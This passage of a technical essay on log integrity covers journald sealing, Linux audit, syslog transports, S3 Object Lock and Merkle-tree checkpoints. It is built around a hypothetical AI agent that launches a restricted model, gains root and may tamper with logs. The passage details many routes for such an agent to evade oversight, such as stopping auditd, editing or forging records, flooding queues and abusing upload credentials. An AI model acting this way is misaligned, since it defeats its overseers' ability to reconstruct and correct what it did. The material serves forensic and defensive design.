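On Fedora, an administrator may not be able to turn sealing on. Jędrzejewski-Szmek (2022), in *Drop forward-secure-sealing code from sd-journal and tools*, removed the feature from Fedora's systemd package to make the installation smaller. He had asked on the developers' mailing list whether anyone used it, and the only reply came from someone who had tried it once, when it was new. In a later Fedora Discussion thread, *Systemd journal forward secure sealing*, a user ran the setup command and found that the package still did not support sealing.

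Debian supports sealing but treats the library it needs as optional. Luca Boccassi wrote in a packaging change that "suggesting" the library was enough, and Debian's package manager does not install suggested packages by default. In a bug report discussion copied on The Mail Archive, a Debian user who had set up the keys himself wondered whether he was the only person using the feature.

### What a verification result lets an investigator say

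Before relying on a pass, investigators should check which period it covers. In the same Debian bug report, *Bug#1091636*, Timo posted results in which files passed although their final minutes were not yet sealed. Without the verification key, journalctl checks only the file's structure but can still report a pass. The sealing check in sdjournal also returns success for a file whose header does not mark it as sealed. A pass is therefore useful only if the program checked the seals for a period that includes 02:10.

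If it did, and if the verification program includes the fix for forged seals and the key stayed secret, investigators can say that journald had the launch entry by 02:15 and that nobody without the 02:00 key has changed it since. They also need separate evidence that the agent did not have root before 02:15, because an agent that became root at 02:12 could have altered the entry and let journald seal the false version, and the journal would still pass every check.

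Investigators can conclude less from a pass when a launch entry is missing, because journald may never have stored the line, or the file that contained it may be gone. journald splits its log across many files, and Dörre and Ottenhues recommend further study of whether verification detects gaps between them. Journal sequence numbers and boot identifiers can help find such gaps. If the files are continuous and every epoch has its tag, investigators can say that nobody removed a launch entry after journald sealed it, but the server may still have started without logging anything.

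A verification failure means that the file differs from what journald sealed, the program has the wrong key, or the sealing itself went wrong. Timo's host produced an error about writing a tag when it rotated the journal, and verification occasionally reported a corrupted file, with no sign of an attack. He could not reproduce the error on newer versions of Debian. A failure alone is therefore weak evidence of tampering. The evidence is stronger if only the section with the 02:10 entry fails, the same host normally passes, and the disk has no other errors. Even then, the failure does not show whether someone added, changed or removed the launch entry, or who did it.

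If part of a journal file is damaged, the rest may still be usable. journald starts a new HMAC after each tag, so a bad section does not by itself invalidate later sections. Some programs, including sdjournal, stop at the first bad tag, so investigators may need another tool to check the rest.

Often verification is impossible because nobody set up the keys or the verification key is lost. The sealing key left on the host at 09:00 cannot replace it, because nobody can compute the 02:00 key from it. If the host never had sealing, the lack of seals is no evidence against the agent, and the host's journal after 02:37 is no more trustworthy than a text log. If records from before the incident show that the administrator had set up sealing, but the host's journals now have no tags, someone may have disabled sealing or replaced the files, although a reinstallation or an update to a package without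 sealing could have the same effect. As Jędrzejewski-Szmek noted when he asked who used the feature, someone who controls the machine can also delete the older journals.

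## The Linux audit log and the delay before a record is safe

journald's seals don't protect entries from the last few minutes before an agent becomes root. The kernel's audit records have a similar weakness. Each one spends a short time in memory before anything protects it, and an agent that becomes root during that time can remove it.

### From a rule to a record

A typical audit rule for program starts is:

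`-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -S execve -k launch`

A system call is a request from a program to the kernel, and `execve` is the call that makes a process run a new program. With this rule, the kernel writes a record whenever an `execve` call finishes and labels it `launch` so that investigators can search for it. The `arch=b64` part limits the rule to the 64-bit version of the call, so recording 32-bit calls requires a second rule.

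Many hosts record no program starts. According to *auditctl(8)*, the manual for the tool that sets audit rules, many systems install a default rule, `never,task`, which makes every new process skip the other rules (Grubb, 2023). If investigators find no audit record of the launch, they should first check whether this rule was active at 02:10.

If the `execve` rule was active, the 02:10 start might produce these two records, simplified and with numeric codes translated into names:

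```
type=SYSCALL msg=audit(1788487803.412:88213): syscall=execve success=yes
  ppid=4120 pid=4133 auid=agent uid=agent
  exe="/usr/bin/python3.12" key="launch"
type=EXECVE msg=audit(1788487803.412:88213): argc=4 a0="/usr/bin/python3"
  a1="/usr/local/bin/vllm" a2="serve" a3="/srv/test"
```

The long number is the time in seconds since the start of 1970, in this case 02:10:03 UTC. The number after the colon, 88213, is the event's serial number. Both records have the same serial number because they belong to the same event.

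The `uid` field contains the account the process runs under, and `auid` contains the account that originally logged in. `auid` normally stays the same when a user switches to root, so a record with `auid=agent` and `uid=root` links a root process to the agent's login. Root can normally change `auid` unless an administrator has locked it. If the harness runs as a system service and nobody logged in to start it, `auid` is usually unset and this link is missing.

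The `ppid` field gives the parent process, 4120, which should have its own earlier record. Investigators can follow these numbers back towards the agent's shell, although Linux reuses process numbers and a server started through Docker has a different parent. The `exe` field gives the path of the program file. For vLLM, this is the path of the Python interpreter, because vLLM is written in Python, and the name vLLM appears only in the arguments.

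### Linking a program start to a model

The last argument, `/srv/test`, is only a path. It could be a link to another directory, or someone could replace the files in it after the server starts but before it loads them. An ordinary user could also write a script called `vllm` that does nothing and run it with the same arguments. The audit record of that command would be accurate even though no model had loaded.

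An administrator can also record access to the weights with a rule that watches a file or directory. The kernel logs when a program opens a watched file and checks whether the program asked to read or write. It doesn't log each read, because that would overwhelm the log. A watch on the restricted model's original directory could show the agent's copy command opening the weights before 02:10. The watch would not cover the new copy in `/srv/test`, and opening a weights file doesn't prove that a server finished loading it.

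Some ways of loading a model leave neither kind of record. A Python process that is already running can load the weights itself, so no new program starts. Programs can also open files through io_uring, a separate kernel interface that needs its own audit rules.

### What root can change

From 02:37 the agent could delete the audit rules, turn auditing off, or stop auditd, the daemon that writes the records to disk. It could also edit auditd's log file, which is plain text without tags. Adding a false launch record is slightly harder. Root can send messages with `auditctl`, but the kernel gives them the type `USER`, so adding a false `SYSCALL` record normally requires editing the file.

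An administrator can lock the audit configuration with `auditctl -e 2`. The kernel then refuses any change to the rules and records the attempt, and only a reboot removes the lock. The security company Tenable recommends the lock in *4.1.3.41 Ensure the audit configuration is immutable*, because users would probably notice a reboot. In the example, a reboot would also stop the copied server.

If the lock was already active at 02:10 and the host has not restarted since, the rules investigators find at 09:00 are the ones that applied to the launch. This assumes the agent has not altered the running kernel, which root can often do. The lock does not protect records already on disk.

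### Serial numbers and lost events

The kernel increases the serial number with each audit event and restarts the count after a reboot. If event 88212 is followed by 88214, event 88213 is missing from the file. Log rotation would not cause a gap in the middle of a file, but the kernel can cause one by discarding a record after numbering it. Someone with root can also hide a deletion by renumbering the remaining lines.

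Records wait in a queue in the kernel's memory until auditd collects them. The queue holds 64 records by default. When it is full, the kernel by default makes processes wait for up to 60 seconds before it starts discarding records. A comment in the kernel source code also lists memory shortages and a configurable rate limit as causes of loss. A record dropped because the queue is full may never receive a serial number, so an unbroken sequence of serial numbers does not prove that the log is complete.

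The kernel counts the records it loses, and `auditctl -s` displays the total. The total doesn't show when the losses happened or which events they involved. The kernel's own log is more useful for timing, because by default the kernel writes a timestamped message there when records are lost. An administrator whose queue had exceeded its limit of 102,400 posted messages to the linux-audit mailing list that showed a lost count of −295,739,022. The count was negative because it had passed the largest number the kernel could display in that field. If it had wrapped around only once, the host had lost about four billion records.

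A large count of lost records around 02:10 could explain a missing launch record. It could also mean that someone deliberately flooded the queue, which an ordinary user can do by making many system calls that match an audit rule. A count of zero at 09:00 is weak evidence that nothing was lost, because *audit_reset_lost(3)* (Grubb, 2025) documents a function that resets the count.

If auditd stops, copies of the audit records may still be in the kernel's log. An older change to the kernel's audit code made the kernel hold records for auditd's return and silently discard them once too many were waiting. The developer warned that this was "NOT a reliable mechanism", but the kernel also kept sending the records to its own log. Even when the queue loses nothing, histories built from audit logs can contain errors because of missing context or gaps in how the system captures events, as Kimm, Mishra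 and Sekar note in *Minding the Gap*.

### How long a record is exposed

auditd writes the records it collects to a file. According to *auditd.conf(5)*, by default it requests a flush to disk only after a set number of records, so a power failure on a quiet host could destroy the latest ones. An agent with root can edit the file whether or not the records have been flushed. A record is safe from undetected changes only when it has a tag that the agent cannot forge or when a copy exists somewhere the agent cannot reach.

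Paccagnella, Liao and colleagues (2020) showed in *Logging to the Danger Zone* that an attacker could remove an audit record before it was safe. They found that events waited in the kernel's buffer for 25 to 250 milliseconds. In their test, an attacker used the Shellshock flaw to run commands on a machine and a 2017 kernel flaw to become root, then removed records of the attack that were still in the buffer. Secure logging systems that added tags after records left the kernel could not detect the removal, because the missing records never reached them.

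One such system was Custos, which members of the same research group had presented earlier that year. It signs logs inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor that the operating system cannot read. Mishra and Sekar point out in *Sealing the Window* that Custos still receives records through an ordinary program and signs them later, so records can be altered before they are signed.

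Mishra and Sekar also measured the delay on newer hardware. Under heavy load, auditd took between one and ten seconds to write a record to its log. They also timed publicly available attacks that give an ordinary Linux user root access. The three fastest of the 15 they examined took 8, 10 and 15 ms, including the time to kill the logging program. An attacker using any of these three could have root access long before auditd wrote the first record of the attack.

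Faster logging software doesn't always remove this delay. eAudit uses eBPF, which lets administrators run small, checked programs inside the kernel without modifying it. Its median delay was about 75 ms under heavy load but about seven seconds on an idle machine. Each processor core collected records in its own buffer and checked the buffer only when a program on that core made another system call, so records stayed there while the core was idle. An inference host that is quiet at night could have the same delay.

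### Sealing each record in the kernel

Paccagnella and colleagues' solution, KennyLoggings, tags each record before it enters the queue. As in Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, a hash chain supplies a new key for every record, so the keys used to tag the attack's records are gone by the time the agent has root. The agent can still remove those records, but the remaining tags should no longer match the expected sequence.

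This added 340 nanoseconds to each recorded system call. In a test that read a single byte, the delay grew by about 20% to 48% as the number of threads increased, because the threads had to take turns using the key chain. Dörre and Ottenhues note that an auditor has to check the log from the beginning because these keys are not tied to the clock. Otherwise, an attacker could write entries with old dates and seal them with a new key.

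*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes another weakness in KennyLoggings, which stored its tags unencrypted beside the records. An attacker could delete the latest records and put back an older tag, and the shortened log would still pass the check. QuickLog2, a later system, combined all the tags into one, which saved space, but a failed check could not show which record had changed.

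Zhao and colleagues built Nitro to fix these problems. It keeps a combined tag in memory and occasionally saves an encrypted copy to the log, so an attacker cannot reuse an old tag and an auditor can narrow down where a change happened. Each processor core has its own key, so cores don't have to wait for a shared one. In their stress tests, Nitro lost almost no records, while the older systems lost between 31% and 98%. An overloaded host running one of those systems could therefore lose the launch record without any tampering.

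WinSeal, the system that Mishra and Sekar built on eAudit, gives every record a sequence number and its own key. If one record is lost, the auditor can still check the later ones, whereas a single loss in KennyLoggings or QuickLog2 makes every later check fail. eBPF's restrictions rule out most standard MACs, so WinSeal uses simple arithmetic. It splits a record into 64-bit blocks m₀ to mᵣ, splits the key into two halves, K′ and K″, and computes:

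t = ((m₀ + m₁K′ + m₂K′² + … + mᵣK′ʳ) mod p) ⊕ K″

Here p is prime. Two different records produce the same tag only if K′ is a root of the difference between their polynomials, and that difference has at most r roots. For a 512-byte record, r is 63, so the chance that an altered record matches the original tag is at most 63 in 2⁶⁴. K″ hides the polynomial's value, so the tag doesn't help an attacker work out K′. The scheme is secure only because WinSeal never uses a key twice.

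The two newer systems are much faster than their predecessors, but each team ran its own tests. Mishra and Sekar found that KennyLoggings and QuickLog2 made programs at least six times slower, although the original papers had reported overheads of around 10%. They reproduced the lower figures with the original papers' lighter workloads. In their tests, WinSeal added about 15% overhead with its tags turned on. An operator would need to measure how many system calls an inference host makes before relying on any of these numbers.

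A failed check is also weaker evidence of tampering after a crash. Ahmad, Lee and Peinado (2022) point out in *HARDLOG* that a crash can destroy records or tags still in memory, and auditors may mistake the loss for tampering.

### Moving records out of root's reach

Ahmad and colleagues designed HardLog to preserve the records themselves, which tags cannot do. It sends the records over a cable to a small separate device. The host can add new records to the device but can't change or delete old ones. Only an administrator who authenticates to the device can delete them.

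Sending every record separately would be too slow. On a fast internal connection, Ahmad and colleagues could write about 54,000 small blocks a second one at a time, while a busy machine can produce hundreds of thousands of log entries a second. HardLog therefore makes the kernel wait until the device has stored the log before a process starts a new program or changes its user account. For more frequent events, such as opening a file, it allows a delay of up to 15 ms before the record is stored. The average slowdown in their 2022 tests was 6.3%.

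Program starts are among the events HardLog waits for, so HardLog suits a disputed launch well. But it needs a modified kernel and special hardware, and few inference hosts are likely to have either. Later designs also relied on special hardware. OmniLog copied each record into a protected area of the same machine, and HitchHiker used memory permissions to block the operating system from accessing the records by a fixed deadline.

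WinSeal gets a similar result on an ordinary machine by sending records to a remote server that only lets the host add records. Its median delay was under 1 ms under heavy load and 3.6 ms when idle, and 90% of delays were under 5 ms. The fastest attack Mishra and Sekar tested took longer than that. A network interruption would lengthen the delay, and during that time WinSeal would depend on its tags.

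### The 02:10 launch and the 02:37 escalation

The agent became root 27 minutes after the launch. Even a ten-second delay would have ended by 02:10:13, so whether the launch record is safe depends almost entirely on where it went. The records of the escalation are much more at risk, because the kernel created them just before the agent could remove them.

| Recorder | 02:10 launch record | Records of the 02:37 escalation |
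|---|---|---|
| auditd, local file only | The agent can change or delete it unnoticed | The same, and some may never reach the file |
| journald collecting audit records, sealed every 15 minutes | The seal would reveal a change | Unprotected, because the epoch is still open |
| Nitro | The agent can delete it, but the tag would reveal this | The same |
| HardLog | Survives | Survive, except possibly some from the last 15 ms |
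| WinSeal with a remote server and tags | Survives | Survive, except possibly the last few milliseconds, where tags would reveal a deletion |

The table assumes that the rules covered these events, the recorder worked properly and the kernel didn't drop the records. Most hosts that keep audit logs probably match the first row, where the 02:10 record is no better protected after 02:37 than an ordinary text log.

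An AI agent usually reads the output of one command before it chooses the next, which often takes seconds. If it became root with one command and only then decided to tamper, HardLog or WinSeal would normally have stored the full record of the escalation before the next command ran. A script that gained root and killed the recorder in one step would not give them that time.

If the escalation records are missing, the first surviving sign of root access shows only the latest time the agent could have become root. The agent may have had root for some time before that, and local audit records from that period are no more trustworthy than those from after 02:37.

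## Remote syslog

Syslog is a more common way than HardLog or WinSeal to get a launch entry off the host. It is a standard message format and a set of protocols for sending log messages to a collector. Syslog has no command for editing or deleting a message, so an agent can't use a shell on the sending host to retract a message once the collector has stored it. In the example, the main question is whether the launch entry reached the collector before 02:37.

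### From the server to the collector

Suppose the inference server runs as a systemd service on a host called `gpu-07` and prints its first line at 02:10:14, a few seconds after the process starts. journald stores the line. A forwarder, usually rsyslog or syslog-ng, then turns it into a syslog message, queues it and sends it over the network. The message may pass through relay machines before it reaches the collector.

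Gerhards (2009), in *The Syslog Protocol*, defined the current format for the IETF, the body that publishes internet standards. In that format, the launch entry might look like this:

```
<30>1 2026-09-04T02:10:14.208Z gpu-07 vllm 4133 - [meta sequenceId="41860"]
  vLLM server version ..., serving model /srv/test
```

The 30 combines the type of source with the severity. System services have code 3 and "info" messages have code 6, so the value is 3 × 8 + 6 = 30. The time, host name, program and process number follow the format version. The square brackets contain optional fields, in this case a sequence number.

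The sending host supplies all of this, including the time. The collector can add the time the message arrived and the address or certificate of the machine that delivered it. The agent cannot change these additions from `gpu-07`, so investigators should check early whether the collector stores them. Some configurations keep only the sender's timestamp.

### What each transport can lose

UDP, the simplest transport, sends each message as a separate packet and never checks whether it arrived. Okmianski (2009) warns in *Transmission of Syslog Messages over UDP* that the network can lose messages without notice. Long messages can also be cut off, because a collector on an IPv4 network only has to accept messages of up to 480 bytes. It might keep vLLM's short opening line but truncate the next one, which lists every non-default setting.

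UDP also gives the collector no reliable way to identify a message's sender. Any machine that can reach the collector can usually send it a launch entry under the name `gpu-07`. The agent could therefore have sent a false entry while it was still an ordinary user. Someone on another machine could also have sent one to incriminate the agent.

TCP resends data that the receiving computer has not confirmed, but the forwarder treats a message as sent once its own operating system accepts it. rsyslog's *How reliable should reliable logging be?* explains that if the connection then breaks, the forwarder cannot find out from the operating system which data never arrived. A reply in the syslog-ng mailing list thread *Reliability of Remote logging via TCP/Syslog-NG* adds that the sender loses at least one message, because the first write after the break still appears to succeed. On a host that has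 logged nothing for hours, that message could be the launch entry.

Rainer Gerhards, rsyslog's main author, looked for a way around this problem and concluded that plain TCP cannot be reliable unless the receiving program itself confirms each message (Gerhards, 2008). When the IETF later published a description of plain TCP syslog, *Transmission of Syslog Messages over TCP* (Gerhards and Lonvick, 2012), it gave the protocol the status "Historic". The risk to any one message is still small. A contributor to a later IETF thread, *Syslog message to Remote Rerver*, called the potential for loss "very slim" in his experience. A broken connection is a good explanation for a missing launch entry only if there are signs of a break around 02:10.

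TLS encrypts syslog traffic, detects changes in transit and lets both machines identify themselves with certificates. If the collector requires a certificate, an ordinary user on `gpu-07` normally can't connect as the host, because only root can read the host's private key. Miao, Ma and Salowey (2009), in *Transport Layer Security (TLS) Transport Mapping for Syslog*, point out two limits. The name in the certificate doesn't have to match the host name inside the message, so another machine with a valid certificate could send an entry that names `gpu-07`. TLS also protects only one hop at a time, so if messages pass through a relay, the collector authenticates the relay and has to trust it to identify the original sender.

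Syslog over TLS still has no confirmation from the receiving program, so a broken connection can silently lose messages, as with TCP. RELP, a protocol that Gerhards designed for rsyslog, adds this confirmation. It gives every message a transaction number, which the collector must include in its reply (Gerhards, 2008, *RELP*). The forwarder keeps each message until it receives the reply and resends it if the connection breaks first.

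If the collector receives a message but its reply is lost, the host resends the message and the collector stores two copies. Two identical launch entries may therefore come from one launch. Entries with the same process number, timestamp and sequence number are almost certainly duplicates, because a second launch would normally have different values.

A RELP confirmation also doesn't guarantee that the message is on the collector's disk, because rsyslog and the operating system both buffer recent messages in memory. According to an estimate in rsyslog's documentation, a modest machine can handle 400,000 messages a second with buffering, but fewer than 100 if it has to finish writing each one to a spinning disk before accepting the next.

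| Transport | What can disappear silently | What waits on the sender | What the collector can authenticate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UDP | Any message | Usually nothing after sending | Nothing reliable |
| TCP | Messages in transit when the connection breaks | Messages not yet handed to the operating system | Nothing reliable |
| TLS | The same as TCP | The same as TCP | The machine at the other end of the connection |
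| RELP over TLS | Messages in memory when a machine crashes | Messages without a confirmation | The machine at the other end of the connection |

### Messages that wait on the sender

If a forwarder uses a reliable transport and the collector is unreachable, it has to keep the messages on the host, where an agent with root can edit or delete them. Lang (2008) wrote on a firewall mailing list that using the sender as a buffer "leaves your logs where you don't want them".

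Suppose the network fails from 02:05 to 02:50. At 20 lines a second and 200 bytes a line, `gpu-07` accumulates 54,000 messages, or 10.8 MB. rsyslog can hold that much in memory, or move messages to disk when its memory queue fills. Either way, the launch entry is still on the host at 02:37, and the agent can remove it before the network recovers. If the network had recovered at 02:20 and the queue had emptied by 02:25, the entry would have been safe on the remote server by 02:37.

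The arrival time is therefore more important than the time in the message. If the collector received the launch entry before the agent became root, the agent could not have tampered with it. An entry dated 02:10 that arrived at 02:51 does not meet this condition if the agent became root between those times.

A full queue can also cause losses. An administrator can set rsyslog to discard less important messages once the queue passes a certain size, and Gerhards's syslog standard recommends discarding the lowest severities first. vLLM logs its start-up lines at "info", the second-lowest of syslog's eight levels, so they would be among the first discarded. The forwarder may report how many messages it dropped, but the standard doesn't require this.

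### Signed syslog

*Signed Syslog Messages* (Kelsey, Callas and Clemm, 2010; RFC 5848) describes a way to authenticate the messages themselves. The host numbers its messages and hashes each one. At intervals it sends a signature block, an extra syslog message that contains a list of these hashes, the number of the first message and a digital signature over the whole block. The host signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

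Suppose the launch entry is message 5,010 and a signature block covers 20 messages starting at 5,001. The auditor first checks the block's signature, then looks for a stored message that matches the tenth hash. If there is one, the launch entry is the same as when the host signed it. If only the tenth hash has no match, message 5,010 is missing or altered. The auditor can't recover the original message from its hash, but can use the hash to verify a copy found elsewhere.

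These signatures can still expose tampering after messages pass through relays, because a relay that changes or drops a message cannot produce a new signature to match. They are also useful when the two sides of a dispute don't trust each other. The collector's owner could invent an entry in an ordinary syslog file, but could not forge a valid signature from `gpu-07` without its private key. The parties would first have to establish that the public key belonged to the host.

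The signing key does not change every few minutes as journald's sealing keys do, so from 02:37 the agent could use it to sign a new message with any date. As Kelsey and colleagues put it, "Any party that controls a private key can sign anything it pleases." The signature on the launch entry is therefore good evidence only if the signature block also reached the collector before 02:37. In one configuration they suggest, the host signs messages within about five minutes, so the block would normally arrive by about 02:15.

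Few systems seem to have adopted the standard. Martin Schütte wrote an implementation for the NetBSD operating system in 2008, while the standard was still a draft. In *To implement RFC 5848 (Signed Syslog Messages)?*, Schütte (2011) told FreeBSD developers that he had never found time to adapt it for their system. He added in a second message that the final standard encodes signatures differently from his code. In October 2025, NetBSD's source code still contained his notes on the draft (NetBSD, 2008), changed since 2008 only by a spelling correction.

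Investigators are unlikely to find RFC 5848 signatures on an ordinary Linux inference host, because the common Linux forwarders did not adopt the standard. When Santos (2021) asked in *Signed Syslog Messages RFC 5848* whether syslog-ng would support it, a developer replied that it was "currently not on our radar". rsyslog 7.3.9 added a different kind of signature, which rsyslog's *[deprecated] How to sign log messages through signature provider Guardtime* describes as signing log files through an outside timestamping service.

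### What the agent can still do

From 02:37 the agent can stop the forwarder, configure it to omit certain messages, or block its connection to the collector. It can also send false messages using the host's certificate, and the collector will accept them because they come from `gpu-07`. Gerhards's standard also describes an attacker recording a machine's normal messages and later resending them with new timestamps. A steady stream of ordinary messages after 02:37 therefore does not prove that the host was behaving normally.

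If the collector deletes its oldest entries when its disk fills, the agent could flood it with false messages until it deletes the launch entry, much as the agent could force log rotation on the host. Storage that blocks deletion prevents this.

The agent could also send a false launch entry at 02:50 with a timestamp of 02:10, perhaps to blame another user. The collector would record that the entry arrived 40 minutes after its timestamp. A network failure can cause the same delay, but it normally delays all of the host's messages. If other messages from `gpu-07` arrived on time throughout those 40 minutes, a network failure is an unlikely explanation.

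### Turning silence into a dated gap

A collector that receives nothing from a host can't distinguish a host with nothing to send from one that has been cut off. Gerhards notes in his description of RELP that a client with few messages may send nothing for hours and may not detect during that time that the collector has closed the connection. A heartbeat, a short message that the host sends at a fixed interval, removes most of this uncertainty. The forwarder also detects a broken connection sooner, so if TCP loses a message, it is more likely to be a heartbeat than the launch entry.

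Heartbeats are most useful if they take the same route as the launch entry. A small service that writes an "info" line to the journal every minute tests journald, the forwarder, the network and the collector. A heartbeat that the forwarder generates itself would keep arriving even if journald had stopped.

Suppose `gpu-07` sends a heartbeat every 60 seconds, and the last one reaches the collector at 02:36:40. If the heartbeats had been regular until then, forwarding probably stopped between 02:36:40 and 02:37:40, when the next one was due. Over UDP, the network might have lost the 02:37:40 heartbeat, in which case forwarding could have stopped as late as 02:38:40. Ordinary messages can narrow the interval. If the host was sending 20 lines a second and the last one arrived at 02:37:06, forwarding stopped at about that time.

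Heartbeats reached the collector at 02:09:40 and 02:10:40, so the route was working shortly before and after the 02:10 launch. If the launch entry arrived at 02:10:14, the later silence and the agent's later root access don't weaken it as evidence, but a script could still have written the line.

If the launch entry is missing, the heartbeats alone cannot show whether the network lost it, because a single message can disappear between two heartbeats. Sequence numbers can help. In Gerhards's standard, the optional `sequenceId` field starts at 1 when the syslog function starts and increases by one with every message. If the two heartbeats are numbered 41,180 and 42,381, there should be 1,200 messages between them, which matches 20 lines a second for 60 seconds.

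If the collector has all 1,200 messages and none is a launch entry, the network did not lose the entry. Either the server never logged it, or something on the host dropped it before the forwarder numbered it. If only message 41,860 is missing and the messages on either side of it are from 02:10:14, one message disappeared when the launch entry was due, but an investigator cannot tell from the number what it contained. At 02:10 the agent was still an ordinary user and normally could not have altered the forwarder's numbering.

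**A possible launch at 03:00.** By 03:00 the collector has missed 23 heartbeats in a row. Random packet loss cannot plausibly explain this, because even on a network that lost one packet in ten, the chance of losing 23 independent packets in a row would be 1 in 10²³. A network failure, a crash, a shutdown or an agent that switched off the forwarder would each stop all the heartbeats. The silence began close to the time the agent became root, but that does not establish which of these happened.

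The collector therefore provides no evidence about whether a server started at 03:00. It would not have received a launch entry during that period even if a server had started.

If forwarding resumes at 03:20 and the missing messages then arrive from the host's queue, they fill the gap in the log, but they are no more reliable than the host's own files because the agent had root and could have altered the queue before they were sent. This applies both to a launch entry dated 03:00 and to a complete series of messages with no launch entry.

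## Append-only storage and independently held checkpoints

Once a launch entry has reached a collector, an agent on the sending host can no longer retract it, but the agent might later break into the collector and delete it, or the company that owns the collector might want to delete it. Write-once storage prevents anyone from deleting or overwriting a file for a set time. A checkpoint is a short cryptographic summary of a log at one moment, held by someone other than the log's owner. Investigators can use it to detect changes to the log, but it doesn't prevent them.

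### Write-once storage

Many operators copy their logs to object storage, a network service that stores whole files, called objects, in named collections called buckets. Amazon S3 is a widely used example. Its Object Lock feature prevents an object from being deleted or overwritten for a fixed period or indefinitely, according to Amazon's manual page *Locking objects with Object Lock*.

Object Lock works only in buckets that keep old versions of their objects, and each lock covers one version. If someone uploads a file under a name that already exists, S3 stores it as a new version and keeps the old one locked.

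Suppose software on `gpu-07` uploads a log file every five minutes. The file with the 02:10 launch entry reaches S3 at 02:15 as `0210.log`, and the bucket has a default retention period of 90 days. S3 blocks deletion of that version until 90 days after its creation time. If the agent uploads an empty file called `0210.log` at 02:50, anyone who downloads the file by name gets the empty one, but the 02:15 version is still in the bucket.

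If a delete request for `0210.log` doesn't specify a version, S3 returns success and adds a delete marker, which becomes the current version. The file then seems to be gone, but S3 has deleted nothing. A request to delete the locked version fails with an "access denied" error. Investigators should therefore list every version and delete marker before concluding that a log is missing. A marker created at 02:50 is evidence that someone tried to remove the file at that time.

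How well a lock holds depends on its type:

| Protection | Who can remove it early |
|---|---|
| Compliance mode | Nobody, short of deleting the whole AWS account |
| Governance mode | A user with the `s3:BypassGovernanceRetention` permission |
| Legal hold, which has no end date | A user with the `s3:PutObjectLegalHold` permission |

In compliance mode, nobody can shorten an object's retention period or switch it to another mode, not even the AWS account's root user. This is the login with full control of the account and is unrelated to root on a Linux host. In governance mode, a request must include an explicit override to bypass the lock, but Amazon's web console adds the override by default, so an administrator with the permission could delete a locked log by accident.

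### The credential that ships the logs

The upload software needs an S3 credential, which is normally stored on the host, where root can read it. From 02:37 the agent can make any request that this credential allows, so the credential should only allow adding objects.

According to AWS, anyone with a credential that includes the bypass permission in governance mode can delete a locked version, shorten its retention period or remove the lock. Someone whose credential allows changes to legal holds could also remove a hold from the file containing the launch entry.

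Permission to set retention periods, `s3:PutObjectRetention`, is a less obvious risk. In compliance mode the agent couldn't use it to shorten the lock on the 02:15 file. But a retention period set on an individual upload overrides the bucket's default, so the agent could give every later file a period of one day instead of 90. An administrator can prevent this with a bucket policy that sets a minimum period. The credential also shouldn't be able to change the bucket's default or its policy. The bucket is safest in a separate AWS account that nobody can administer from the inference host, because deleting the account is the only way around compliance mode.

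As with syslog, the agent could still send false logs and alter any entries the host has not yet uploaded. With uploads every five minutes, those include the entries from 02:35 to 02:37.

### Hash chains and checkpoints

Object Lock protects a file after it arrives, but the bucket's owner still decides what to put in it. If the owner is a party to the dispute, the other side may want to check the log without relying on the owner's word. One common method is a hash chain, in which the hash for each entry also covers the hash before it. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, write it as:

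Cᵢ = H(Cᵢ₋₁ ‖ Xᵢ)

Here Xᵢ is entry i, Cᵢ is the chain's value after that entry, and the chain starts from an empty value. Each value depends on every entry so far, so if someone changes entry 5, C₅ and every later value no longer match.

Unlike journald's seals, this chain uses no secret key, so anyone who can write to the whole log can change entry 5, recompute the hashes from there on, and end up with a consistent chain. A host that logs 20 lines a second writes 48,000 entries between 02:10 and 02:50, and an ordinary processor can recompute that many hashes in well under a second. Cutting entries from the end is even easier, because the shorter chain is already valid.

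A checkpoint exposes such a rewrite, just as a file hash stored on another machine exposes an edited file. If the host sent the current chain value to another organisation at 02:15, the agent can't remove the launch entry later without causing a mismatch. With SHA-256, the value is 32 bytes and doesn't reveal the entries. Entries after the latest checkpoint aren't protected. If the last checkpoint before the break-in was at 02:30, the agent could rewrite every entry made after it.

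Whoever holds the checkpoint has to be independent of the log's owner, who could otherwise replace both the log and the checkpoint. The owner could also publish checkpoints where many people will keep copies. Crosby and Wallach suggest a newspaper as one possibility.

Hash chains are slow to check because an auditor needs every entry between the one being verified and a later checkpoint. Crosby and Wallach estimate that verifying a random entry in a log of 80 million could take 800 MB of data. The operator of an inference host may also refuse to hand over that much of its log if the entries include customers' requests.

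### Proving that one entry is in the log

Crosby and Wallach's design instead uses a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one is left. For a log with eight entries, h1 to h8 are the hashes of the individual entries, and the rest of the tree is:

```
h12 = H(h1 ‖ h2)          h34 = H(h3 ‖ h4)
h56 = H(h5 ‖ h6)          h78 = H(h7 ‖ h8)
h1234 = H(h12 ‖ h34)      h5678 = H(h56 ‖ h78)
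root = H(h1234 ‖ h5678)
```

This root is a hash and has nothing to do with the root account. Suppose another organisation holds it as a checkpoint, and the launch entry is the sixth of the eight. To prove that the entry is in the log, the owner gives the auditor the entry and three hashes: h5, h78 and h1234. The auditor then:

1. hashes the entry to get h6;
2. combines h5 and h6 to get h56;
3. combines h56 and h78 to get h5678;
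4. combines h1234 and h5678 to get the root.

If the result matches the checkpoint, the auditor knows that the launch entry was the sixth entry when the owner issued the checkpoint, without having seen the other seven. To pass off a different entry, the owner would have to find two inputs with the same hash, which is impractical with SHA-256. Crosby and Wallach also put a 0 before each log entry and a 1 before each pair of hashes when hashing them, so that nobody can present a pair as an entry.

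Each time the log doubles in length, the proof grows by one hash. For a log of about a million entries, the proof contains 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. In Crosby and Wallach's log of 80 million entries, a complete proof was about 3 kB.

The number of entries in a log is rarely a power of two. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019), an explanation of these trees for programmers, divides a log of 13 entries into complete trees of eight, four and one, then joins their roots. This can make a proof up to about twice as long. Public logs of website certificates use the same kind of tree, and the Chrome browser relies on them to check some certificates.

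### Proving that nobody rewrote the log between checkpoints

An inclusion proof covers one entry under one checkpoint. Investigators may also need to know whether the log behind a later checkpoint still contains everything from an earlier one. Suppose the log had six entries at the 02:15 checkpoint and eight at the 02:30 checkpoint:

```
02:15 checkpoint = H(h1234 ‖ h56)
02:30 checkpoint = H(h1234 ‖ H(h56 ‖ h78))
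```

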